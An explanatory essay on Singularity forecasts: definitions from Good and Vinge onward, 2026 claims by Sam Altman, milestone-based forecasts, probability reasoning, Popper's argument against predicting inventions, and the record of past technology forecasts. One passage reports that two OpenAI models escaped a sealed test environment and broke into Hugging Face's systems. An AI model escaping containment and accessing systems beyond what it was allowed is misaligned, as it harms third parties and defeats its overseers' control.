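# How confident can anyone be that a technological Singularity is near?

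## What a Singularity forecast claims

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress far faster than before. Most people who forecast one expect that intelligence to be a superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such forecasts go back to the 1960s, and the heads of several AI companies added their own in 2025 and 2026.

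The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that people often omit. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

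Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "Singularity", a metaphor he borrowed from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier described progress as approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. He argued from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection can test a change only by trying it in the world, whereas humans can imagine the results and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace us in a similar way. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030.

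The name has misled people ever since, because in mathematics a singularity is often a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge rejected that interpretation in 1998. He meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

### One word, several claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to contribute to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* by commenting on the idea. Thirteen did, but they were discussing different things.

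The philosopher Nick Bostrom found at least three separate claims in the word "Singularity": Verticality (progress so fast that its curve on a graph is almost vertical), Superintelligence (minds smarter than any human come to exist) and Unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards). If the first two came true but Unpredictability failed, people could say either that there had been no Singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal but worth settling, and he wanted Unpredictability left out of the definition because it stopped people from thinking about what comes after a Singularity.

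Vinge answered that Verticality was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He reduced his own concept to two points: that superhuman intelligence seems a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some more years, and that progress would then become qualitatively harder to understand. Neither point specifies a speed or a firm date. In the two-week e-mail debate that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them. Anyone who forecasts a rapid Singularity by 2030 is claiming much more than Vinge's two points, and needs evidence for the speed and the date.

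The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick brought a different division into the same discussion, one that he credited to the futures researcher Anders Sandberg. In a "transcension", people change themselves so far, for instance by copying their minds into computers, that they become something unknowable. A "prediction horizon" is a date beyond which we cannot foresee or understand much of what happens. An "inflexion point" is the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow down. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later wrote the slowdown as an equation:

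X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ the speed at which it grows, r a growth rate and K the upper limit on what anyone can know. Growth speeds up until X reaches half of K, then slows. Someone who dates the Singularity in this sense predicts when acceleration will end, which is nearly the opposite of what most forecasters mean.

In 2009 Sandberg counted nine meanings of "Singularity" in the literature, with three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Writers often combine these ideas as if they belonged together. Yudkowsky (2007), an early advocate of the intelligence-explosion view, pointed out that the modest versions of the three ideas support each other while the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human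 AI, contradicts the claim that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival.

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, gives a general form that fits most of these versions. Someone proposing a singularity hypothesis picks out a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will bring about a discontinuity in human history. This form is a good test of any dated forecast. If the forecaster has not said which quantity, or how much growth would count as a discontinuity, nobody will be able to tell whether the date was right.

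### The date depends on the definition

On a podcast released on July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk agreed with Altman. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because he wanted to see AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. OpenAI's models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, until people shut them down.

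Zahn, Quiroz-Gutierrez and Altman used different tests for the Singularity. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) described the threshold as the point where the technology can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans. Altman seems to have meant something more gradual. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he spoke of an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point. He had already written in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that "the takeoff has started". Fortune (2025) explained that takeoff is the field's word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. On Altman's reading, people can be in a Singularity while their daily lives stay much the same.

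Sam Altman's own predictions show how much the date depends on the event being forecast. He says the Singularity has already arrived, but a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), recalled that in 2025 he had expected AI to surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. The futurist Ray Kurzweil left a wider gap between events in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity itself, when people and computers essentially merge, around 2045.

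The most detailed denial came from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They credited Vinge with a precise definition, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. Vinge's text is looser, because he treats the making of ever smarter machines as a likely consequence of superhuman intelligence rather than part of the definition. Riemer and Peter argued that current systems meet neither condition. A language model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. A better model requires another training run, which people start.

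A model's fixed parameters matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's argument requires machines that design better machines, and a model with fixed parameters would meet that requirement if it designed and trained its successor. The human role is the stronger objection, because an intelligence explosion that depends on people at every step can go no faster than they do. Riemer and Peter also denied that "more intelligent than humans" has a clear meaning, because AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. That is a fair criticism of the phrase, but forecasters can answer it by specifying the tasks they mean.

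A shared definition does not end every dispute, though. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed about whether it had been met.

### Narrower milestones

Many forecasters now avoid the word and predict particular kinds of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario with the title *AI 2027*, works with milestones that run roughly from easier to harder:

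- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would give up its human software engineers rather than give up the AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at those same tasks, so it differs from a Top-Expert-Dominating AI only in its margin.

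These terms are clearer than "the Singularity" but still awkward to check. Whether an AI counts as an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on what a company would choose in a trade it will probably never face. Outsiders will have to infer that choice from how the company spends its money and its researchers' time.

The milestones all describe what an AI can do, so reaching one would not in itself be a Singularity, which is a change in technological progress in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, distinguishes between the time until a system with given capabilities exists, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until humans are no longer involved in AI research. He expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because the first would do the research that builds the second. This is Good's argument,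 now called recursive self-improvement. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, define recursive self-improvement as the threshold beyond which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention. They treat its arrival in 2027 as an open question, with arguments on both sides.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of milestone. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, which thezvi reproduces, all the forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A headline announcing "superhuman AI in 2027" could refer to either milestone.

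### Probabilities over dates

A complete forecast is a probability distribution that divides 100% of the probability among the possible dates and "never". The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the Singularity is as likely as not to have happened. The most likely date is the year with the largest share of the probability, which may be well before or after the median. Forecasters seldom give an average date, because "never" can't be averaged with dates.

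A window is a fixed period, such as 2027 to 2030, within which a forecaster predicts an event will happen. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities assigned to each year in it. Good, for example, gave a probability of more than 50% to the window from 1965 to the end of the twentieth century.

People tend to quote only the median of a forecast, which omits much of the information in it. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both report a median of 2030 for the same milestone at the start of 2027.

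| When the event happens | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 16% |
| 2028 | 4% | 13% |
| 2029 | 15% | 12% |
| 2030 | 70% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 9% | 29% |
| Later or never | 1% | 20% |

Ana gives a 20% probability that the Singularity arrives in 2027–2029 and a 90% probability that it arrives in 2027–2030. Ben gives 41% and 51% for the same windows. Both forecasts pass 50% during 2030, so they have the same median year, but Ana is much more confident than Ben that the Singularity will arrive by the end of 2030 and less confident that it will arrive by the end of 2029. The single most likely year is 2030 in Ana's forecast and 2027 in Ben's.

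A forecaster's median date limits the probability they can give to a window that starts today. The window must get at least 50% if it includes the median, and at most 50% if it closes before the median. So a forecaster with a median of 2033 cannot consistently be "very confident" of a Singularity by 2030.

Whether Ana's 90% is justified depends on her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred events to which she gives 90% will occur. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a first Singularity can happen only once. If 2030 ends without one, Ana can reply that one in ten of her 90% forecasts should fail. Her calibration on other questions is some evidence, but those questions will mostly concern more ordinary events, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over.

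Some probabilities also come with a condition. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, meaning that neither companies nor governments choose to hold AI development back. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster has to weigh both cases. Say she gives a milestone 60% within some window if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. Then:

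0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475

Her overall probability for the window is 47.5%, so a reader who quotes the 60% without its condition presents as likely something she considers slightly less likely than not.

### Whether, what and when

A forecast that a Singularity will arrive by a certain date depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. One is AI that can do AI research without people, from choosing the problems to finishing the system, and better than the best human researchers. The other, which only some forecasts need, is a much faster way of turning designs into physical things. This is perhaps molecular manufacturing, in which programmable machines would build products by placing molecules in chosen positions.

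A Singularity forecast involves three separate questions: whether a Singularity will ever happen, what people will have to invent first, and when it will happen. Confidence about one does not justify confidence about the others. In 1993 Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence that the event would occur, which is reasonable, since any one route would be enough. But this leaves open which invention to watch for, and different inventions could take very different lengths of time. When he ranked his scenarios in the 1998 debate that Finney and colleagues took part in, he put a very fast transition first and, second, a future with no Singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity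 of software.

The probability of a Singularity within a given period is the probability that one ever happens, multiplied by the probability that it falls within that period if it does. Someone who is 95% sure of an eventual Singularity, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would happen in 2027–2030 if it ever did, should put the probability of one in those years at 9.5%. Proof that a Singularity is inevitable would raise that figure only to 10%, because it wouldn't show when one would happen.

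## Whether inventions can be predicted at all

Predicting when the Singularity will happen means predicting inventions that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove by logic alone that nobody can do this scientifically. If he was right, trend lines and expert surveys cannot give a date a scientific basis. His argument does not show that inventions can never be predicted, but part of it holds and makes precise dates hard to justify.

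### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out what comes next. Marx's sequence of feudalism, capitalism and socialism is the usual example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from Popper's preface. Its core is two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
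2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation using the knowledge of his day and, as McDonough notes, could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. Strictly speaking, the premise is itself a prediction about history, because Popper's argument requires that knowledge continue to affect it. That prediction is safe, and people who expect a Singularity accept a much stronger version of it.

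The second premise is the problematic one. Popper found it convincing in itself: "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He conceded this was not a proof and said he had a separate one. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest quotes the proof's conclusion that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a predictor can find out what it will conclude next week only by doing the work that leads to the conclusion, and by then it already has the result. Popper applied this to whole societies of scientists as well as to individual scientists.

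Popper accepted that economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. In the passage that naimisha_forest quotes, he ruled out predicting historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. This limit is little help to Singularity forecasters, because they are forecasting the growth of knowledge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper argued that social scientists can't predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Most scientific predictions, he said, are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow." An astronomer gets an unconditional prediction by combining conditional laws with facts about where the planets are now. This works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, and human society is none of these.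 Popper also thought historicists had mistaken trends, such as technical progress, for laws, when a trend can stop if the conditions behind it change.

Popper could accept a conditional prediction as scientific, such as "If spending on AI keeps doubling and present methods keep working, a Singularity will happen by 2030". But to get an unconditional probability from it, a forecaster still has to predict whether spending will keep doubling and whether the methods will keep working.

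### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credited to Popper. A forecaster in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody else will. To predict an invention you have to say what it is, and if the concept is radically new, describing it amounts to inventing it.

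The argument depends heavily on what counts as "radically" new. MacIntyre replied to the apparent counterexample of Jules Verne's flying machines that anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two concepts, so a flying machine was new but not radically new. He added that Verne had only foretold the flying machine, whereas MacIntyre's argument concerned predictions with rational grounds.

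This concession covers most of what Singularity forecasters want to predict. Everyone has the concepts of a researcher and a machine, and Good had combined them by 1965. By MacIntyre's standard, a Superhuman AI Researcher is much more like a flying machine than like the wheel. We can also describe one without building it. The Stone Age story is persuasive partly because a wheel is so simple that describing it is nearly the same as explaining how to make it, which is true of few modern inventions.

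MacIntyre also argued that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He thought a program that predicts which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years would need a procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no general procedure of this kind exists. MacIntyre's conclusion doesn't follow, because Church's theorem only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, while his program only had to identify some of the statements that people would prove. A program could be right about some statements, or right nine times in ten, without contradicting the theorem, and that is enough for a probabilistic forecast.

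### What is wrong with the second premise

According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, Popper's error was to define future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. By that definition nobody has it now, but this doesn't tell us whether we can predict what people will come to accept. A professor would make the same mistake by telling a class that they won't know some of the exam answers because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason given is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains a question the class can't answer.

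Mises Wire also mentions a milder reply but doesn't pursue it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. This reply is more useful here because it separates knowing that something will come from knowing how it works.

Ordinary research plans depend on the difference between predicting that we will learn something and predicting what we will learn. A hospital that begins a four-year drug trial can predict that in four years doctors will know much more about whether the drug works, but not what they will find. Popper's slogan doesn't rule out this kind of dated prediction about future knowledge. Neither does his formal proof, which concerns a predictor that tries to work out the results themselves. Similarly, anyone who knows how fast a computer runs can be sure it will finish multiplying two enormous numbers by Friday, without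 knowing the product.

MacIntyre himself accepted regularities of this sort. One thing he thought we could predict about society is that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. That is a weak prediction about when knowledge will arrive. Mises Wire grants that much of what people learn in the next century will surprise us. But we know this from experience, so how much we can foresee is an empirical question, and the answer differs between inventions.

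### Content, function and date

A forecaster may be predicting the content of an invention (how it works), its function (what it does) or its date.

Popper and MacIntyre are right that nobody can predict the content of a new idea. If AI that outdoes the best human researchers requires an idea nobody has had, then nobody can describe its design without having that idea. Most of what would follow a Singularity is unpredictable for the same reason. A superintelligence's discoveries would include ideas that no human has had, so nobody could list them in detail beforehand, just as in the wheel example. This comes close to the Unpredictability that Bostrom wanted to leave out of the definition.

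Neither philosopher, however, gives a good reason to think it impossible to predict an invention's function. People could say what television would do before anyone could make it. But a clear function is no evidence that an invention will ever exist, since a perpetual motion machine has a clear function too. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as physics or progress on earlier versions.

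How well a forecaster can date an invention depends on whether she can list the remaining steps. The hospital can predict when its results will arrive because it knows every stage of the trial. If AI companies can build an Automated Coder by doing more of what they already do, a forecaster can estimate how long that will take. If they need a new concept, she can only guess how long finding it will take. Much of the disagreement between confident and doubtful forecasters is about whether a new concept is needed, which logic cannot settle.

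Some people have claimed to know what will happen without saying when. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, reports that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin held that social scientists can predict just as natural scientists can, but only the direction of events, because Marxism did not claim to know the speed of social processes. Because such a forecast gives no dates, no single year can refute it, and it is useless to anyone who wants to know about 2030.

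MacIntyre gave three more sources of unpredictability, all of which make dates harder to predict. People cannot predict their own actions when those depend on decisions they have not yet made. Rivals try to mislead each other, and trivial accidents can change the outcome of great events. An AI company has not yet decided everything it will do in 2029, its competitors hide their plans, and a fire at a chip factory could delay everyone by months.

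Forecasts can also change the events they predict. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and head off the revolution. If many people believed a predicted date for the Singularity, the forecast could attract investment that brings the Singularity forward, or regulation that delays it.

### Drexler's reply

In "Predicting and Projecting", a chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular manufacturing, agreed with Popper that nobody can know the content of new scientific knowledge in advance. But he thought engineering was different, and called predicting the details of future technology "merely difficult". Scientists try to find out something they do not know, while engineers try to make something work and can use known physical laws to analyse a design long before anyone can build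 it. Projecting a technology, in this sense, means working out what those laws allow, not predicting what people will actually do.

Drexler later called this method exploratory engineering. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Drexler as describing it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than "the time-bound consequences of human actions".

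Rockets are the standard example of an invention predicted before anyone could build it. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that early in the twentieth century, engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminum structures. They lacked the expertise and metalworking to build such vehicles, but those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

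The central equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, is short:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the propellant is gone. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometers per second. The ratio m₀/m₁ must therefore be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so propellant has to make up about 88% of the mass at launch. That is difficult but possible, and dropping empty stages on the way makes it easier.

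A reader of Tsiolkovsky in 1903 could have been certain that orbit was possible, but the rocket equation can't be used to calculate whether it was ten years away or a hundred. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, after two world wars and heavy military spending on missiles, and no one could have predicted the wars or the spending from the equation.

Drexler was careful about how much the method could show. According to Nanotechnology Now, his rules were to reject any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those that accepted physics describes. The designs that pass set a lower bound on what is possible. Future engineers may do better, or may never build these devices. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, a report on Drexler's later work, calls the time needed to reach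 these technologies "unknown".

It is easier to show that AI is possible than it was for rockets. Human brains already do research, so physical law must allow it. But AI designs are harder to analyse. Nobody has an equation that gives a machine's research ability from its design, as Tsiolkovsky's gives a rocket's speed from its masses, so people have to build the system and test it.

### Do inventions follow once their prerequisites exist?

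Perhaps somebody always makes an invention once its ingredients are available. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued for this in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They argued that an inventor combines elements the surrounding culture already has, so once the elements are there, more than one person is likely to combine them. The steamboat, for example, was hard to avoid once people had boats and steam engines.

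Robert K. Merton, a sociologist of science, and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), Merton suggested that even discoveries with one discoverer are multiples in principle, because other scientists were often close behind and gave up when they saw the result in print.

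One of MacIntyre's own examples supports them. He said nobody could rationally have predicted Alan Turing's theorem of the 1930s, which underlies much of computer science. Yet Turing and Church independently settled the same question about mathematical proof in 1936. The logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed it in 1928, and a well-informed person in 1935 could sensibly have bet that it would be answered within a few years, without knowing what the answer would be.

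A serious weakness of these lists as evidence is that they contain only discoveries people made. The Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon of 1783 needed little besides cloth, paper and fire, which had all existed for centuries. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but other biologists didn't rediscover them until 1900. This counts as a multiple discovery, yet anyone who had tried to predict its date from its prerequisites could have been wrong by decades.

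The historian of science Derek de Solla Price tested how far chance alone could explain the pattern, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one at random. The share of apples with k hands on them is approximately

P(k) = e⁻¹/k!

This gives 184 apples with two hands on them, 61 with three and 15 with four, close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17, but it also leaves 368 apples untouched. So Merton's list of multiples is about what we would expect even if more than a third of the discoveries that were ripe in a given period went unmade.

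If inventors came upon inventions at random, with an average of five inventors per invention, the chance that all of them would miss a particular one would be below 1%. AI companies are deliberately pursuing the same famous and well-funded goal, so it is reasonable to expect that one of them will reach it soon after the prerequisites are in place. The remaining uncertainty is about what those prerequisites are. We know that the boat and the steam engine were enough for a steamboat because people have built steamboats, but nobody can yet list what a Superhuman AI Researcher requires and be sure the list is complete.

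Suppose that one idea is missing, and that in any year researchers have a 10% chance of finding it if they haven't already (a hazard rate of 10% a year). The chance of finding it within four years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The median wait is between six and seven years, with a 5% chance of less than about six months and a 5% chance of more than 28 years. The range is this wide even when the rate is known exactly. A forecaster could be 90% confident of the idea within four years only if the hazard rate were at least about 44% a year.

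### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The forecaster in that example knew that something was missing, but she may also have overlooked a possibility altogether. Philosophers of science deal with this by adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others on the list is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this hypothesis in 1970.

The catch-all makes room for surprises, but it is awkward to use, because it is too vague to imply anything about what we should observe. Say a forecaster gives 50% to the hypothesis that present methods produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2030, 40% to the hypothesis that obstacles she knows about delay it, and 10% to the catch-all. A year of rapid progress follows. She thinks such a year had an 80% chance under the first hypothesis and a 40% chance under the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,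 makes her new probability for the first hypothesis

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × x)

where x is the chance of rapid progress if the truth is something she has not thought of. She has no way to calculate x. If it is 0 the answer is 71%, and if it is 1 the answer is 61%. Had she started with 40%, 30% and 30%, the answer could lie anywhere from 43% to 73%. A forecaster in that position who announces 58% is reporting a precision she does not have.

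In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called "reverse Bayesianism" for revising her probabilities when the overlooked possibility occurs to her. Under this rule, she would shrink the probabilities of all the old possibilities in the same proportion to make room for the new one. If she had given 60% to one outcome and 40% to another, and now thinks a third deserves 20%, the first two become 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who know that they may be unaware of something and take this into account when they choose.

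The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson replied in 2021 that rationality does not always require the old ratios to stay fixed, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose it occurs to our forecaster for the first time that an AI might have seen a test's questions during training. She then has reason to trust high scores less, so early arrival should become less likely relative to late arrival, which changes the three-to-two ratio. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, she cannot protect a date by setting aside a fixed share for the unknown and leaving the rest of her forecast unchanged.

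Steele and Stefánsson also observe, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them, even though they cannot foresee the surprise. A chemist repeating a routine reaction can assign very little probability to the catch-all, which covers outcomes the chemist has not thought of. Someone forecasting an unprecedented kind of AI should assign it much more, and the best guide to how much is how often similar forecasts have been wrong.

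Surprises can delay an invention or bring it forward, as the discovery of fission brought forward nuclear energy. Someone who is nearly certain that no Singularity will happen before 2060 therefore needs a catch-all for surprises just as much as someone who is nearly certain of one by 2030. But the effect of surprises depends on the forecast. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of a Singularity within some period starting now, unforeseen shortcuts can add at most ten percentage points, while unforeseen delays can take away up to ninety. If the forecaster gives 10%, shortcuts can add up to ninety points and delays can take away at most ten.

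## How past forecasts of inventions and machine intelligence turned out

People close to an invention often misjudge when it will arrive. In 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

Nuclear energy is a more complicated case, because one physicist correctly foresaw how it could work but later lost confidence in the idea. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. But he couldn't find an element that would sustain one, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held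 his patent, that there was no need to keep it. That same month, two chemists in Berlin made the discovery he had been missing when they found the first evidence that uranium atoms split. The first reactor ran four years later.

AI researchers have more often been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they were still far from that in 1985.

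We can't learn how often forecasters are wrong from stories like these, because people choose which ones to retell by how they turned out. People rarely quote the physicists who correctly dismissed other ideas. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments on the subject are anecdotal, with believers listing old forecasts that look prescient and doubters listing embarrassing ones. A fair test needs a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

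### How often technology forecasts come true

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) took "very likely" to mean 90–95% confidence, which would make Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident.

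Military forecasters seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller. Ten senior scientists working for the U.S. Army scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, had put the system on sale or was using it, even as an experiment. The average score was 0.76. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeated this result as grounds for NATO to rely on such forecasts.

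Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87 in that study, against 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. Albright had found the same divide, with about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts correct and fewer than half in other fields. He attributed this to computers already getting cheaper and better at a steady rate in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This lends mild support to forecasts of AI, but less to forecasts of a Singularity that also requires new ways of making physical things.

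However, the 76% depends on a generous definition of success. Kott and Perconti did not require the technology to be in wide use, and they counted a forecast for 2020 as a success even if the technology had arrived in 2005. They also dropped forecasts that were too vague to score. They had no way to count technologies that nobody predicted, which they call a profound limitation.

Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti summarize, were stricter about dates. They counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the time between forecast and event, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by up to six years in either direction. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The two studies used different forecasts, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole gap between 14% and 76%. But we should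 expect such a gap if people can foresee what an invention will do much better than when it will arrive.

None of these percentages measures skill, because nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can build a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Measuring skill requires comparing the forecasts with what a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would have predicted on the same questions, and he found that this was rarely possible. Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and many of their forecasts were too vague to score. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that does well on IQ tests and can do nothing else would count.

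Muehlhauser also checked a popular claim that experts do no better than chance when forecasting five years ahead. The claim comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. The experts' accuracy did decline toward chance at longer range, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from the claim. He concluded that the old forecasts are too poor a source to show how well long-range forecasting can work, not that it is impossible.

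### The futurists

In 2022 Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to get around the problem of selection by choosing people who were not famous for being right. Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "big three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions, marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how difficult it had been at the time. These are the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones:

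| Writer | All predictions correct | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

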